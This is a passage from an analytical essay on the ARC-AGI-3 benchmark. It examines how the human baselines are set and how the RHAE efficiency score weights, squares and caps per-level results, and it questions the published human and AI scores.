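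For ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation divided its tasks so that average human accuracy on the public and private evaluation sets differed by no more than one percentage point, so human results on the public tasks were a good guide to results on the private ones. This is not true of ARC-AGI-3, because the Foundation deliberately made the 110 private environments harder than the public ones.

The ARC Prize Foundation has not published completion rates for either private set. Stanford's AIMS Lab, in a catalogue entry also titled *ARC-AGI-3*, notes that the Foundation releases per-environment results only for the 25 public games. In September 2026, ARC Prize repeated that humans can solve 100% of the environments, but it still did not say how many people had solved the private ones.

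Under the threshold, if ten people tried each private environment, at least 20% of them must have solved it. Since the private games are harder, their average solve rate is probably below the public set's 45% (excluding lp85), but nobody outside the Foundation can tell whether it is nearer 40% or 25%. The Foundation could publish the number of players and solvers for each private environment without revealing how the games work.

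## Which human the AI is compared with

The Foundation used the test sessions to decide which games to keep and to set a numerical human baseline for each level of every game. It scores AI systems against this baseline. The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* presents the baseline as one of three reference points for human play.

The first is the optimal playthrough, an estimate of the fewest actions needed to solve an environment if the player already understood it completely. The second is the best first run, the sum of the lowest action counts that any participant achieved on each level, even if they came from different people. The third is the human baseline, which can equal the best first run but cannot be lower, because the Foundation takes it from further down the same ranking of action counts.

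According to the paper, the gap between the optimal playthrough and the best first run is the number of actions needed to explore an environment and learn how it works. In the ls20 example, these are the invented newcomer's 18 extra actions. But the best first run on each level comes from the luckiest or sharpest participant, so the gap probably understates how many actions a typical person needs to explore. It also includes any moves the player wasted after understanding the level. The optimum is also an estimate, so finding a shorter route would widen the gap even though nobody had explored more.

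momom2 complains that the baseline is close to optimal in some environments and far from it in others, and concludes that it is very noisy. Some of this variation is intentional, because a level with obvious rules needs little exploration and a level with a hidden switch needs a lot. The rest depends on which few people happened to play, and the choice of person matters most here.

### The second-fastest player

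At launch, the baseline for a level was the second-lowest action count among the participants who completed it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the reason stated in the documentation at the time, which was that leaving out the top player filtered out outliers while keeping a realistic standard of competent play. The Foundation ranked players separately on each level, and on many levels far fewer than ten people finished, so the article is slightly off in describing the baseline as the second-best of ten players per environment.

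scaling01, the commentator on X, objected that the Foundation talked about "regular people" but compared AI with the second-best of them instead of the average. François Chollet replied that the second-best count was still a long way from an optimal first play, as was even the best. He called the baseline very achievable and predicted that most of the people reading his reply would do significantly better.

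Later results support Chollet on the first point. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, in one of its test setups, used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. The Foundation had switched to an easier baseline by then, so the figure overstates how much room there was to beat the original one, but there was clearly some. This doesn't answer the objection, however, because a baseline can be far from optimal and still be much better than the ordinary participant.

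How far ahead depends on the number of people who finished the level. Suppose the finishers are a random sample of all the people who could finish it. On average, the share of those people who would be faster than the *k*-th fastest of *n* finishers is

*k* / (*n* + 1)

If ten people finish a level, about 2 in 11 (18%) of all the people who could finish it would be faster than the second-fastest. The share rises to 33% with five finishers and 50% with three, so the second-fastest of three is an ordinary finisher. scaling01's objection is therefore strong for levels that many people completed and weak for levels that very few did.

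The launch rule also made the baseline stricter as more people were tested, even if they played no better than those before them. This is a flaw regardless of how demanding a baseline should be. Fifteen people finished the last level of lp85, the public game with 54 plays, so its baseline came from someone whom only about 13% of capable players would beat. Only two people finished the last level of bp35, and its baseline came from the slower one.

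### Luck and the move to the median

On 14 April 2026 the Foundation replaced the second-lowest action count with the median as the human baseline. It said recordings of play on the public games had revealed a "luck factor". On at least one level, players could not work out the best route from the start, and an unlucky early choice put the lowest possible action count out of reach, however well they played after that. The Foundation accepted hidden information as a normal part of many of its games, but objected to a baseline so tight that one unlucky guess could dominate the score.

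A made-up level shows how luck could set the baseline under the old rule. The player has to choose one of four doors, with nothing on the screen to distinguish them, and anyone who picks the right one finishes in fewer actions than anyone who doesn't. If ten people finish the level, there is a 76% chance that at least two of them guessed right. The baseline, which was the second-lowest action count, then comes from a lucky player, and an AI system that reasoned perfectly would still miss it three times out of four. Under the new rule the baseline is the sixth-lowest count, and the chance that six or more people guessed right is 2%.

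ARC Prize also wrote that a single unusually efficient run would no longer define the baseline, but the old rule already ignored the fastest run. It took two such runs to define the baseline, which can easily happen on a level like the one with the doors.

For an even number of finishers there is no single middle player, and the Foundation takes the slower of the two in the middle. It calls this the upper median, "upper" because the action count is higher. The paper's own phrase is "upper-median best human", which momom2 says makes no sense, and the word "best" does indeed add nothing. The table compares the two rules, using the formula above for the last two columns:

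| People who finished the level | Baseline at launch | Baseline since 14 April 2026 | Capable players faster than the launch baseline | Capable players faster than the current baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2nd fastest | 2nd fastest | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 2nd fastest | 2nd fastest | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 2nd fastest | 3rd fastest | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 2nd fastest | 3rd fastest | 33% | 50% |
| 10 | 2nd fastest | 6th fastest | 18% | 55% |

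The new rule is more consistent because the baseline is now near the middle of the finishers, however many there are, but it changes nothing on levels with two or three finishers. The human results that ARC Prize released in April include 11 such levels among the 183 in the public games. Five are in su15, where only three people got past the fourth level, and the other six are in g50t, sp80, ka59 and bp35. The 11 levels include the final level of each of these five games.

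When only two people finish a level, both rules discard the faster run and use the slower person's action count as the baseline. If that person took 300 actions because they wandered around before understanding the level, the baseline is 300. The launch rule was meant to exclude outliers, but in this case it keeps the slower run even when that run is the outlier.

ARC Prize's current documentation gives three reasons for using the upper median: it reflects typical proficient play, it reduces the effect of luck on any one level, and it is based on real play instead of theoretical speed-runs. The third also applied to the old baseline. The first two are good reasons for the change, although "typical" means typical of people who finished.

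ARC Prize put the effect at 0.5 percentage points for both humans and AI. This is the net effect of two changes, because ARC Prize also raised the cap on the score for a single level on the same day, and it has not published separate figures. The four AI models tested at launch cannot have gained half a point on average, because the revised paper lists their scores at between 0.1% and 0.5%, with an average of 0.3%. For people, half a point looks too small. On a level with five finishers, the third-fastest used to fall short of the baseline and now sets it, which should noticeably raise the scores of middling players. ARC Prize may have averaged over a different group of runs, such as public submissions, but it doesn't specify one.

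The paper is only partly up to date. Its scoring section uses the upper median, but its list of the three reference points still defines the human baseline as the second-best first run and presents this as the official rule. The current documentation and ARC Prize's September post both use the median, so the list is almost certainly left over from the launch version.

### Only finishers count

For each level, the Foundation ranks only the people who completed it. As participants drop out, the group that sets the baseline gets smaller and probably stronger. In su15, at least 10 of the 13 participants completed the first level, so that level's baseline comes from the sixth- or seventh-fastest person. From the fifth level on, the baseline comes from the second-fastest of the three remaining people.

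Including people who failed a level would be hard because they have no action count for it. If they were all ranked last, the person in the middle of the ranking would often have no count. This would happen on the final level of every public game that most participants failed.

The comparison is also fair in one respect, because an AI system that completes the fifth level of su15 has completed the first four, as had the three people it is compared with. It measures the system's efficiency relative to people who can do the same thing, rather than to the general public, most of whom never got that far.

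The late baselines are probably stricter than they would be if everyone had finished, because the time limit removes some of the slowest players and anyone who understands a game well is likely to both finish it and waste fewer actions. Those who finish are not necessarily the most efficient players, though, since a patient person can finish with many moves.

There is a hint of this in the game re86. ARC Prize reports that five people finished it, four with a score of 100% and one with 89%. Those scores are higher than a median of the five would guarantee, since only the three fastest would be sure to match or beat it. But other people also cleared the first six of the eight levels. Eight people cleared levels three to six, where the baseline is the fifth-fastest count. If the three who later dropped out were also the slowest on those levels, all five finishers would have met the baseline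 there. The higher cap could also explain the scores, since it lets a player make up for a slow level with a fast one. Anyone could tell the two explanations apart by comparing how finishers and dropouts played the early levels in the public recordings.

### A baseline assembled level by level

ARC Prize writes of the "median human", but the baseline for a whole game need not describe any one person's play. Each level has its own ranking, and a different participant may set the baseline on each. An invented game with three levels and three finishers shows what this can do:

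| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 12 | 15 | 70 | 97 |
| Player B | 14 | 60 | 18 | 92 |
| Player C | 50 | 16 | 20 | 86 |
| Best first run | 12 | 15 | 18 | 45 |
| Human baseline | 14 | 16 | 20 | 50 |

Every player got badly stuck once, each on a different level. The median on each level is unaffected by the player who got stuck there, so the baseline for the game adds up to 50 actions, although nobody finished in fewer than 86. An AI system that played exactly like one of these people would use far more actions than the baseline on the level where that person got stuck.

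The baseline can also add up to more actions than any player used, as it would if each player had one unusually fast level and two slow ones. This is less likely, because the minimum number of actions in a level limits how much faster than usual a player can be, while a player who gets stuck can use hundreds of extra actions. The baseline therefore tends to describe somebody who plays at an ordinary pace and never has a bad level, which is a more demanding standard than an ordinary player's whole run. The baseline had this property at launch and kept it after the move to the median.

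### The word "average" and the new game versions

The scoring documentation states that the Foundation uses the upper median "rather than the average" for the baseline. ARC Prize's guide for developers who want to build their own games describes the field that stores the baseline as a list of "average action counts per level", but the field is optional and the guide is not about official scoring, so "average" is most likely loose wording. An actual average would usually be an easier standard, because one person who gets stuck can raise it a lot. If five people finish a level in 20, 24, 30, 36 and 190 actions, the average is 60 and the median is 30.

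The other unresolved question, whether the games' levels changed, matters more. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) shows that 15 of the 25 public games got a new version on 14 April, the day the rule changed, but it doesn't describe the changes to those games. New baselines alone would not explain the new versions, because the new rule also applied to the ten games that kept their old ones. If the Foundation altered the levels, action counts from the earlier versions might not be a proper standard for the new ones.

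Neither the changelog nor the April post mentions testing people again. *Workspace Optimization* (2026), a paper about an AI agent that writes and corrects its own model of each game, compares the old and new figures. The combined baseline of the 15 games rose from 9,215 to 10,253 actions, or 11.3%. Applying the new rule to the Foundation's existing recordings would also raise the baseline, so the increase is not evidence of new measurements. Some of the increase must also come from the game cn04, which went from five levels to six.

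The extra level in cn04 must have been tested on people before its public release, because the recordings released on the day of the update include six participants who completed all six levels. For this game, at least, the Foundation already had the human data it needed.

The new ranking may not explain most of the 11.3%, because *Workspace Optimization* lists vc33's baseline as unchanged. At least six people completed each of vc33's seven levels, so the new rule should have moved its baseline from the second-fastest player to the fourth or fifth. With the same recordings, the total could stay the same only if the players from second place to the new position had tied on every level, and a tie is very unlikely on the sixth level, which takes about 50 actions. If the new ranking does explain most of the 11.3%, the second-fastest finishers needed only about a tenth fewer actions than the middle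 ones, and the original objection to the baseline made less practical difference than it seemed to.

The Foundation may have replaced vc33's human data and happened to get the same total, or the published numbers for this game may not have followed the announced rule before or after the change. There is no good evidence that the Foundation remeasured any of the 15 baselines, but it has not ruled this out. The recordings of vc33 are public, so anyone could count the actions on each level and check whether the current baseline is the median.

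## How an agent's score is calculated

The Foundation calls its official score Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE, pronounced "ray". To calculate it, the Foundation scores each level separately, combines the level scores into an environment score, and averages the environment scores. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and an agent completes the level in *a* actions, its level score is

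(*h* / *a*)²

up to a maximum. A level that the agent doesn't complete scores zero. Later levels count for more, because the weight of each level is its number. An environment whose *n* levels score *S*₁ to *S*ₙ therefore scores

(1 × *S*₁ + 2 × *S*₂ + … + *n* × *S*ₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*)

Every environment counts equally in the total, however many levels it has. In an official test on the 55 semi-private environments, a perfect result on one environment adds 1.8 percentage points to the total.

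The Foundation has used two versions of this rule since the launch:

| | Launch rule (25 March 2026) | April rule (since 14 April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | Second-lowest action count | Upper median |
| Highest level score | 1 | 1.15 |
| Separate cap on the environment score | None | The completed levels' share of the total weight |

To illustrate the calculation, this section uses an invented environment with five levels, as in the Foundation's own examples. Real environments have at least six.

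| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Ratio | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | not completed | – | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | | **15** | **7.03** |

The agent completes 80% of the levels but scores 7.03/15, or 46.9%. Both versions of the rule give the same result with these baselines because the agent never beats the baseline, so the caps make no difference.

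A plain average of the five ratios, without squaring or weights, would be 66%. Squaring lowers it to 57.8%, and weighting lowers it again to 46.9%, because the agent failed the level that counts most. The Foundation used the plain average until 9 March, 16 days before the benchmark came out, when it added both squaring and weights. These changes are listed in the release notes for its toolkit, the open-source software for running the games (ARC Prize, 2026).

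### Squaring the ratio

The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* justifies squaring as a way to separate near-human play from much less efficient play. Under a linear formula, an agent that took twice as many actions as the baseline would get 50%, which the Foundation considered too generous. With squaring, that agent gets 25%, and one that takes three times as many actions as the baseline gets 11%.

The penalty is also steep close to the baseline. An agent that takes 13 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 59%, and the official prompt includes an instruction to win but none to use few moves. The Foundation's argument would also support a milder penalty. With an exponent of 1.5 instead of 2, an agent that takes twice the baseline number of actions would score 35% instead of 25%, and the argument includes no reason to prefer the lower score.

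momom2 objects that the metric is in practice close to a binary test of whether the AI matches the best human. This is too strong. The agent in the example gets partial credit on two levels where it falls short, and neither version of the rule uses the best human as its baseline. But the objection fits slow systems better, since everything from three times the baseline upwards is squeezed into the bottom 11% of the scale.

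Squaring also favours uneven play. If two levels have equal weight and a baseline of 10 actions each, an agent that takes 20 actions on both averages 25%. An agent that takes 10 on one and 30 on the other averages 56%, although it also used 40 actions. The second agent may not be the better learner, and the Foundation did not choose squaring to reward unevenness.

### Success weighted by Path Length

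The Foundation says that its formula was inspired by Success weighted by Path Length (SPL), a measure that Peter Anderson and colleagues proposed in 2018 for robots and simulated agents that have to find their way to a goal. For each task, SPL uses the formula

*s* × *l* / max(*p*, *l*)

where *s* is 1 if the robot reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't, *l* is the length of the shortest possible path, and *p* is the length of the path the robot took. The final score is the plain average over all tasks. A robot that takes a route twice as long as necessary gets 50%.

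RHAE keeps the rule that failure earns nothing and more efficient success earns more, but it squares the ratio, weights the levels and compares the agent with a person instead of the best possible solution.

If the shortest solutions in the example took 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 actions, half the human baselines, SPL would give the agent 50%, 40%, 25%, 50% and 0%, an average of 33%. This is lower than its RHAE of 46.9%, even though SPL is linear, because SPL compares the agent with a player who already knew the solution. The two measures give the same score on the third level, where the agent took twice as many actions as the human baseline. With these shortest solutions, an agent that completed a level in fewer actions than that would score higher under RHAE, and one that took more would score higher under SPL.

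A score based on the shortest path wouldn't depend on which ten people came to a test centre, and it wouldn't need a cap, since nobody can beat the shortest path. But unlike the human baseline, the shortest path makes no allowance for exploration. *Witness* (2026), which applies RHAE to a different set of puzzle games, also reports a version that uses the optimal action count as its reference. Publishing both scores would be useful for ARC-AGI-3 too, because an agent can be efficient by human standards and still take far more actions than the shortest path requires.

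### Separate levels with unequal weights

The Foundation scores each level separately instead of comparing an agent's total actions over a whole environment with the human total, because long levels would outweigh short ones in a total. In vc33, playing the long sixth level 10% less efficiently would add as many actions as the whole first level takes. Separate scores also show where an agent is weak, and they prevent it from wasting moves on one level because it is still under budget for the environment.

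A few exploratory moves lower an agent's score far more on a short level than on a long one. Three extra actions reduce the level score to 39% if the baseline is 5 actions, but to 89% if it is 50. Earlier levels have less weight, so the effect on the environment score is smaller when the short level comes first. In a six-level environment, the first level accounts for 1/21 of the total, so those three extra actions would lower the environment score by about 3 percentage points.

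The weights are meant to limit the influence of early levels, because an agent may complete a tutorial level by chance, while later levels require a fuller understanding of the game. In a six-level environment, the last two levels carry 11/21 of the weight, or just over half. An agent that completes only the first four levels, at exactly the human baseline, scores 47.6%.

The scoring gives the most weight to later levels, which have the least human data. In su15, levels five to nine carry 35/45 (78%) of the weight, but only three people set their baselines. In bp35, the final level carries 20% of the weight, but only two people finished it. The Foundation's reason for weighting later levels more heavily is sound, but the result would be more reliable if more people had completed them.

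Because the levels must be played in order, an agent that gets stuck on the third level can't score on the more heavily weighted later levels, even if it could have played them well. The same rule applies to people, but it makes the score a poor guide to how many of an environment's mechanics an agent could learn.

### The caps on levels and environments

Without a cap, a shortcut on one level could outweigh everything else in an environment's score. The Foundation gives the example of an AI that exploits a glitch to finish a level in 2 actions when the baseline is 20. The ratio is 10, which becomes 100 after squaring.

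Ordinary good play can have a similar effect. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes an agent that builds a program to predict how each game behaves. The agent finished the game m0r0 in 259 actions, against a human baseline of 1,107. If it had been equally far ahead on every level, its uncapped score for m0r0 would have been about 1,830%. That game alone would have added 73 percentage points to its average over the 25 public games.

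The launch rule capped the score for each level at 1, so doing better than the baseline on one level could not make up for falling short on another. ARC Prize noticed that some players beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level except one and still scored below 100%. An agent could score 100% overall under this rule only by matching or beating the baseline on every level of every environment.

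Raising the cap to 1.15 lets an agent offset a weak level with strong ones. Suppose a second agent plays the same five-level environment and uses far fewer actions than the baseline on the first four levels, but takes 100 actions on the fifth, twice the baseline. Its environment score is 75% under the launch rule. Under the April rule as documented, the first four levels score 1.15 each and the environment score rises to 85%. An agent earns the full 1.15 on a level if it uses at least about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

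How much a strong player can make up for a weak level depends on which level it is. The second agent could still get 100% for the environment if it took up to about 20% more actions than the baseline on the fifth level, or five times as many actions as the baseline on the first, because the first level carries so little weight.

Under the rule announced in the same post, an agent that scores 100% must have completed every level, but it may have been less efficient than the baseline on some of them. ARC Prize also wrote in the post that an AI scoring 100% has beaten every level at or above the median human efficiency, but this is no longer true under the new rule.

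The April rule also caps the environment score, because level scores above 1 could otherwise make up for a level that the agent never finished. If an agent earned 1.15 on each of the first four levels and failed the fifth, its score without this cap would be 11.5/15, or 76.7%. The cap limits it to the completed levels' share of the weight, which is 10/15, or 66.7%. *Witness* explains that a strong level can therefore compensate for a weak one, but never for an unsolved one. The cap is also 66.7% for the original agent in the example, so it doesn't affect that agent's score of 46.9%.

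The caps leave little room to measure better-than-human play. An agent that uses 80% fewer actions than the baseline gets the same level score as one that uses 10% fewer, and no environment can score above 100%. The caps suit a benchmark that measures how far AI is from people, but they are a weakness once several systems are near the top. *VISTA* also reports total action counts so that readers can distinguish runs with the same RHAE.

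### Two readings of the 1.15 cap

The April cap has two published versions. ARC Prize's current documentation limits the score for a level to 1.15. The formula in the revised technical paper limits the ratio of baseline to agent actions to 1.15 and then squares it, so a level can earn up to 1.3225, although the paper's text gives the limit as 115%. At launch the cap was 1, so capping before or after squaring gave the same score.

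With the higher cap, the order matters a good deal. The second agent, which is far ahead on four levels and takes twice the baseline on the fifth, scores 85% under the documented rule but 96.5% under the paper's formula. The paper's formula would remove almost all of the penalty for its slow play on the most important level.

The public scorecards of individual runs show that the software squares first and caps afterwards. Courtis and colleagues recalculated 1,296 level scores in that order and reproduced the published values. They also matched the published totals to two decimal places for all seven scorecards that used the April rule. If the software had capped before squaring, the fastest levels would have shown scores above 1.15.

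The scorecards leave little doubt that the documented rule is the one in use and that the paper's formula is a mistake, though checking the toolkit's source code would be more direct. The scorecards cover the public games, and there is no sign that the Foundation scores the private ones differently.

### The cut-off at five times the median

The Foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, because running a frontier model on a full set of environments could cost tens of thousands of dollars in early 2026. Under the April rule, the human number is the median. In the worked example, the Foundation would stop the agent on the fifth level after 250 actions.

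Under the April rule, the lowest possible score for a completed level in an official run is (1/5)², or 4%, which an agent gets if it finishes just before the cut-off. The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* illustrates the formula with an AI that takes 100 actions on a level with a baseline of 10 and scores 1%, but in an official run the Foundation would stop that AI after 50 actions and it would score zero. The current documentation repeats the example.

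At launch, the paper described the cut-off as five times the number of actions a human takes "on average", but the score compared the agent with the second-fastest person. So on a level where the average was 20 actions and the second-lowest count was 10, an agent could take 100 actions and score 1%.

The Foundation acknowledges that the cut-off may make scores "somewhat lower" than they would be with unlimited actions. The agent loses little on the level where it is stopped, because finishing that level so slowly would have earned less than 4%. It loses more on the later levels, which it never gets to play.

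Suppose the agent in the worked example had needed 160 actions on the third level, where the cut-off is 150, and had still played the fourth at the human baseline. Its environment score would be 42.6% without the cut-off but 15.2% with it, because it would keep only its scores for the first two levels. The rule most penalizes an agent that is slow to understand a new mechanic but then uses it well. It is a reasonable way to control costs, but it makes the official score partly a measure of how quickly an agent gets past its worst level.

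Independent researchers often use different limits. Courtis and colleagues gave their agent 2,000 actions per game and stopped it after more than 500 on a single level. Another agent in their comparison used 3,058 actions on tn36, where the human total is 317. The official cut-off would have allowed it at most 1,585. Scores on the public games can therefore include levels that an official run would not have reached, even when the researchers use the official formula.

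### The launch results under both rules

The revised technical paper gives new scores for the four models that the Foundation tested at launch:

| Model | Developer | Launch rule | April rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 0.00% | 0.10% |

Three scores rose, as expected under a more lenient rule, but GPT-5.4's fell. The rule change alone cannot explain this, because if the Foundation had rescored the same runs on the same games with the same human data, every score would have stayed the same or risen. The upper median of the human action counts is never lower than the second-lowest count, so no ratio can fall. The level cap went up, and the new cap on environments removes only credit that the launch rule would not have given.

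Rounding is not a good explanation either, because the Foundation appears to have rounded the new figures to one decimal place, which would have turned 0.26% into 0.3%.

The simplest explanation is that the Foundation ran the models again. That would also explain why Grok 4.20's score rose from 0.00% to 0.10%, which rescoring could hardly have caused. Even if Grok had completed a level so slowly that its score rounded to zero, the human baseline would have had to more than triple to raise that score to 0.10%.

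Scores can vary a lot between runs of the same system. In two runs of the agent described in *Workspace Optimization*, the score on r11l rose from 47.6% to 88.6%, while the score on sb26 fell from 94.0% to 48.0%. Such swings are more likely to cancel out for an agent that completes many levels than for a model that completes only a few.

The Foundation may also have changed the private games or their baselines. It has published no list of such changes, but its April update made scoring stricter for the public games su15, whose total baseline fell from 566 actions to 361, and ka59, whose total fell from 826 to 730. The new ranking alone can't lower a baseline, so the Foundation must also have changed the levels or the human data for these two games, unless the old figures didn't follow the stated rule.

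Because of the squaring, such changes have a large effect on scores. An agent that matched the old baseline on every level of su15 would now score about 41% if each level's baseline had fallen by the same proportion. The baseline for sc25 rose from 216 actions to 350, so on the same assumption, an agent that matches it today would have scored about 38% before. This is a good reason not to compare public-set scores from before and after 14 April. Courtis and colleagues left two older results out of their main comparison because 15 of the games and the level cap were different.

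The changes in the launch results are also tiny in absolute terms. If a model completes the first level of a single six-level environment at the human baseline, its total score on the 55 semi-private environments rises by 0.09 percentage points, which is more than GPT-5.4's fall of 0.06 points. A single tutorial level could have reversed the order of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 at launch, so their ranking meant very little.

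Such low scores also don't show how many levels a model completed. If every environment had six levels, a model could score about 0.2% by matching the human baseline on the first level of two or three environments and completing nothing else. It could also score 0.19% by completing the first level of all 55 environments, a sixth of all levels, with five times as many actions as the human baseline. The second model can reliably get started in an unfamiliar game, though it wastes many moves, while the first can hardly play at all. Reporting the number of completed levels beside RHAE, as Courtis and colleagues do, would distinguish them.

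The scoring rule makes the gap between AI and people look wider, but it didn't create the gap. Opus 4.6 had the highest April score of the four, at 0.5%. If we again assume that every environment had six levels, we can estimate how much the rule could have lowered that score. Because of the cut-off, squaring leaves a completed level with at least a fifth of its linear credit, and the weights can lower the score by a further factor of at most 3.5. Undoing both would therefore raise the score to no more than about 9%.

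## What "humans score 100%" means

The launch announcement's headline used "score" for both humans, at 100%, and frontier AI, at 0.26%. The AI figure is an average of RHAE scores. The human figure could mean that people can finish every environment, that a player who matches the human baseline on every level gets 100%, or that a typical person would get 100%.

In the Foundation's testing, at least two participants finished each environment on a first run, so people can finish every environment, but no single person finished them all. Participants attempted somewhere between six and nine environments each. At the average pace of just under nine minutes per attempt, playing all 55 semi-private environments would take about eight hours. An AI model's official score covers all 55, so no participant has a comparable total.

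A player who matches the baseline also gets 100%, but only by definition. When the player's action count equals the baseline, the ratio is 1 and so is its square. This would be true however well or badly the people who set the baseline had played. ARC Prize uses 100% in this sense in its scoring documentation, where it explains that an AI scoring 100% has completed every level while matching or surpassing human efficiency.

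The Foundation's accounts of the study don't include an average human score under its own formula, but the public results are detailed enough to show that the average is far below 100%.

### A ceiling on the average human score

Under both the launch rule and the April rule, a player's score for an environment can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight, however efficiently they play. The number of levels each person completed therefore sets an upper limit on their score, and the average of these limits is an upper limit on the average human score.

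For example, ft09 has six levels, so the weights add up to 21. According to the table that ARC Prize published in April, its ten players got this far:

| Levels completed | Players | Highest possible score for each |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 21/21 = 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 6/21 = 28.6% |
| 2 | 2 | 3/21 = 14.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 1/21 = 4.8% |
| 0 | 2 | 0% |

The ten limits add up to 461.9%, so the average is at most 46.2%. The four people who finished contribute 40 points of that maximum, and the other six contribute 6.2. The median score is lower, at no more than 21.4%, because the fifth- and sixth-best players completed three levels and two levels.

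The same calculation works for the other four public environments that had exactly ten players, since the table lists every run:

| Environment | Players who finished | Ceiling on the average score |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| ar25 | 5 of 10 | 73.6% |
| vc33 | 6 of 10 | 70.7% |
| ft09 | 4 of 10 | 46.2% |
| ka59 | 3 of 10 | 43.6% |

Only r11l leaves open the possibility that the average player scored 100%.

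The other 20 public environments had more than ten players, and the table lists only the ten best runs for each. However, the unlisted players cannot have completed more levels than the tenth listed player, and the table gives the number of people who finished. If the unlisted players did as well as these figures allow, the average ceiling for all 25 environments is 64%. If the unlisted players who didn't finish completed no levels, it is 59%. The ceilings for su15, g50t and sp80 are at most 35%.

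The average would be 64% only if everyone played efficiently enough to earn full credit for the levels they completed. The true average must be lower, because some people took many more actions than the baseline. Suppose one of the four people who finished ft09 matched the baseline on the first three levels but took twice as many actions on the last three. That person would score 46% instead of 100%, and the ceiling for the game would fall from 46.2% to 40.8%.

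Inefficient play can only lower the average so far, though, because the baseline comes from the participants' own results. Only four people completed the last three levels of ft09, and the third-fastest of them should set the baseline on each level, so at least three of the four match or beat it. In re86, where ARC Prize gives individual scores, the five people who finished averaged 98%. Failure to finish probably lowers the average human score much more than slow play does.

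### Why people who finish can score below 100%

Even if everyone finished, the average would not have to be 100%. Imagine an environment with two levels and three players, all of whom complete both:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Total actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 10 | 30 | 40 | 68% |
| Player B | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100% |
| Player C | 30 | 10 | 40 | 91% |
| Human baseline | 20 | 20 | 40 | |

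Player A's ratio on the first level is 2, which squares to 4, but the documented cap reduces the level score to 1.15. On the second level, the ratio is 20/30, so the level score is 0.44. The second level counts double, so the environment score is (1.15 + 2 × 0.44)/3, or 68%. Player C has the same two level scores in the opposite order and gets 91%, because the higher score is on the level that counts double.

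All three players used 40 actions, as many as the baseline, yet their scores average 86%. The formula lowers a score more for a slow level than it raises it for a fast one, so uneven play reduces the overall score. Under the launch rule, with its lower cap, the average would be 81%.

In the think-aloud study by Liu and colleagues, the 144 successful runs contain 136,876 actions, or about 950 per completed game. The new baselines that *Workspace Optimization* gives for the 15 games republished in April average 684 actions per game. The comparison is loose because the study covered all 25 games, a few very long runs can raise an average a lot, and the study's instructions put detailed talking ahead of finishing quickly. Still, it fits the expectation that many people who finish a game take more actions than the baseline.

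### The published distribution of human efficiency

The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* charts how efficiently people completed the public levels. The chart covers 1,614 level completions in 340 sessions, two fewer than the 342 runs in the public data. An efficiency of 100% means the player took as many actions as the median person who completed that level, and a higher figure means fewer actions.

About half of the completions must score at or above 100%, because the baseline is a median. The share on each level is slightly more than half, such as four of seven finishers or five of eight. Over 183 levels, this comes to between 56% and 61% of all completions, ignoring ties and assuming that the baselines come from these same runs.

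This would be true of any group. If the Foundation had calculated the baseline from the play of chess grandmasters or small children, just over half of that group's level completions would also have been at or above 100%. The informative part of the chart is its spread, which shows how much slower or faster than the median people can be.

The chart also leaves out the 929 cases in which a participant didn't complete a level. Each would count as zero in an AI system's score.

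### The Human Intelligence Harness

The Foundation has reported one result derived from human play on the same scale as the AI scores. In the technical paper, it announced an open-source harness that replays human moves and "scores 100% on all public environments". It wanted to show that a high score on the public set can come from the developers' knowledge of the games, without any intelligence in the system.

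ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which lists results mostly from outside developers, includes a Human Intelligence Harness from the Foundation with a score of 95.3%. The entry does not explain why the score is below 100%.

A program should have been able to score 100% easily, under either version of the rule, by replaying the fastest human run of each level. The games are deterministic, so the same moves produce the same result each time, as long as each level starts in the same state for everyone. The fastest run also, by definition, takes no more actions than the baseline.

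The 4.7-point shortfall may arise because the harness replays one person's whole run for each game and the Foundation scored those runs under the launch rule. Under that rule, one slow level was enough to keep a run below 100%, so 25 strong but imperfect runs might fall short by about this much. Under the April rule, the best run in each game should come closer to 100%.

The other possible explanation is that some recordings no longer matched the games. The leaderboard entry is dated 14 April 2026, the day 15 of the games got new versions. If a level's layout had changed, the old moves might no longer complete it. If the replay failed on the first level of just one game, that would lower the score by 4 points, which is most of the shortfall.

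*100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026), a post for the software company Agno, provides some evidence against failed replays. It lists a "human baseline" of 95.4 with all 183 levels completed, which is probably the same result with different rounding. If so, the harness lost points for extra actions rather than unfinished levels. But Bedi doesn't explain where the figure comes from, so the single-run explanation is more likely but not certain. The harness's scorecard could settle the matter because it would show the result for each level.

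Calling the 95.4 a "human baseline" is misleading in any case. Bedi reports that Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash beat it with 96.42, using notes that another model had written while playing the same games, although it completed only 179 of the 183 levels. The official human baseline corresponds to 100%, which the model didn't reach. And if the 95.4 does come from replays of successful human runs, it doesn't show how well the typical participant did, because participants' average score cannot have been above 64%.

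ARC Prize's submission rules now exclude "human-derived answer keys" from the community leaderboard, even if they score well. The Foundation's own harness is one of these answer keys, so its listing makes sense only as a demonstration.

### A pass rate next to an efficiency score

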